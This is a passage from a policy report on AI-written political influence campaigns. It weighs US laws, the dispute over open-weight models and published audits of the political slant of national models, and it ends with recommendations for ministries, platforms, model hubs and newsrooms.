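- California's AI Transparency Act, as amended in 2025, requires AI services with more than a million monthly users to mark images, video and audio, but not text;
- the Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work inside the country for a foreign client to register and label their material;
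- a 2018 executive order allows sanctions on foreigners who interfere in American elections.

If the team targeted American voters, the bot law would fit best, but only if the team's accounts were almost entirely automated. An account whose posts a person chooses and publishes might not count as a bot. The registration law would matter if the team hired Americans to help, and sanctions could follow once investigators had identified the team's members. None of these laws depends on which model the team used or how the model was tuned.

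### The dispute over open weights

People who want to restrict open weights point out that each capable release gives influence operators an alternative to hosted models, with no provider to stop misuse. The EU's marking duties strengthen this argument because they make output easier to trace only when it comes from a hosted model.

Defenders reply that a new release should be compared with what operators already have. The US agency NTIA took this view in 2024, when it found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks. For political text, one more release adds little risk, because models from 2024 are already good enough to write posts and filler articles, and the best-documented campaigns mostly used hosted models.

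Much of what we know about slanted models also comes from research on open weights. Waight and colleagues showed that scripted news changes a model's answers by training Llama on it, which they could do because its weights are open. Investigators need a base model's weights to establish where a derivative came from. Hosted models allow some of this research, but their providers can change or withdraw them before a study is finished.

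Another reason is that a local university can adapt an open-weight model for Kazakh or Ukrainian speakers, whom a company in San Francisco has little commercial incentive to serve well. The European Commission gives research, innovation and economic growth as its reasons for exempting open-source developers from some duties.

Governments also want independence from foreign companies, which can raise prices, block a country's access or change a chatbot's political answers without notice. An open-weight model removes much but not all of that dependence. Some models that Japanese companies built on Qwen reproduced Beijing's position on Taiwan, and a country that adapts an American or Chinese model still relies on a foreign developer for the next one.

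Slanted text alone is a weak reason to restrict open weights. The harm from one more text model is small and uncertain, while restrictions would immediately hurt researchers and speakers of small languages. The case for restriction could become stronger if open-weight models became able to run a campaign from start to finish, including its accounts and conversations. A government that wants to restrict open weights because of cyberattacks or biological weapons should argue for that separately.

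### Publishing audits of national models

*Friend or Foe* argues that the main threat to a region's control over its information is the untested belief that a model adapted to a culture will resist propaganda against that culture. Four models and one war are too little evidence for that claim. But the researchers are right to ask whether the people who deploy such models can anticipate, disclose and account for the models' political orientation. Publishing an audit would be the obvious way to do this.

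The research doesn't set out what an audit should contain, but its results suggest some requirements. Lapa looked much worse in Russian than in English, so an auditor should test every language that users are likely to try, including an opponent's. Gemma's score on Ukrainian nationhood depended on the format, so the auditor should vary the format and read the written answers. The auditor should also ask the base model the same questions, to show what the adaptation changed, and repeat the audit for each new version.

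This needn't be expensive. *Friend or Foe* used 60 combinations of question, language and format per model, which take minutes to run. Most of the work is choosing fair questions and having people who know the subject read the answers. A developer who chooses the questions alone will be tempted to leave out embarrassing topics, so outsiders should choose at least some of them.

The US government already asks its suppliers for something similar. An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and lets suppliers meet part of this requirement by disclosing their instructions to the model, their specifications or their test results. Disclosure is the more useful part of the rule, because if officials decide what counts as neutral, a supplier may tune its model towards the views of whoever is in power.

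Audits would have shown Academia Sinica the problem with its chatbot's answers about Taiwan's National Day. But they can't reveal anything about the team's model, because nobody outside the team can query it.

### Which measures suit whom

A ministry that buys or funds a national model should make a published audit a condition of the contract. It can also pay for reliable text in the local language, which helps every later model. To counter covert campaigns, it would do better to fund investigators who trace servers, payments and staff than to buy software sold as able to recognise AI text. In the EU, anyone can complain to the national authority about an unlabelled AI news site, so a ministry can report a small site without denouncing it publicly.

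Platforms should prioritize finding accounts that share devices, networks and registration patterns. They should use text detectors only to help sort accounts they already suspect, and give people a quick way to appeal. When they remove a network of accounts, they can share the technical traces with other platforms and, where privacy law allows, give researchers the posts.

A model hub can require uploaders to name the base model, and it can check that claim against the weights and remove models that impersonate another developer. Showing each popular model's answers to a standard set of political questions would help honest users more than banning slanted models.

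Newsrooms that use AI need an editor to check the facts and take responsibility for the text. Under the EU's guidelines, the duty to label the text returns if AI substantially changes it after the editor approves it. When newsrooms report on a suspected campaign, they should find out who owns the site and whether its sources exist before asking what wrote the articles. They should also report the size of the campaign's audience, so that a network with a few hundred readers doesn't look like a national threat.
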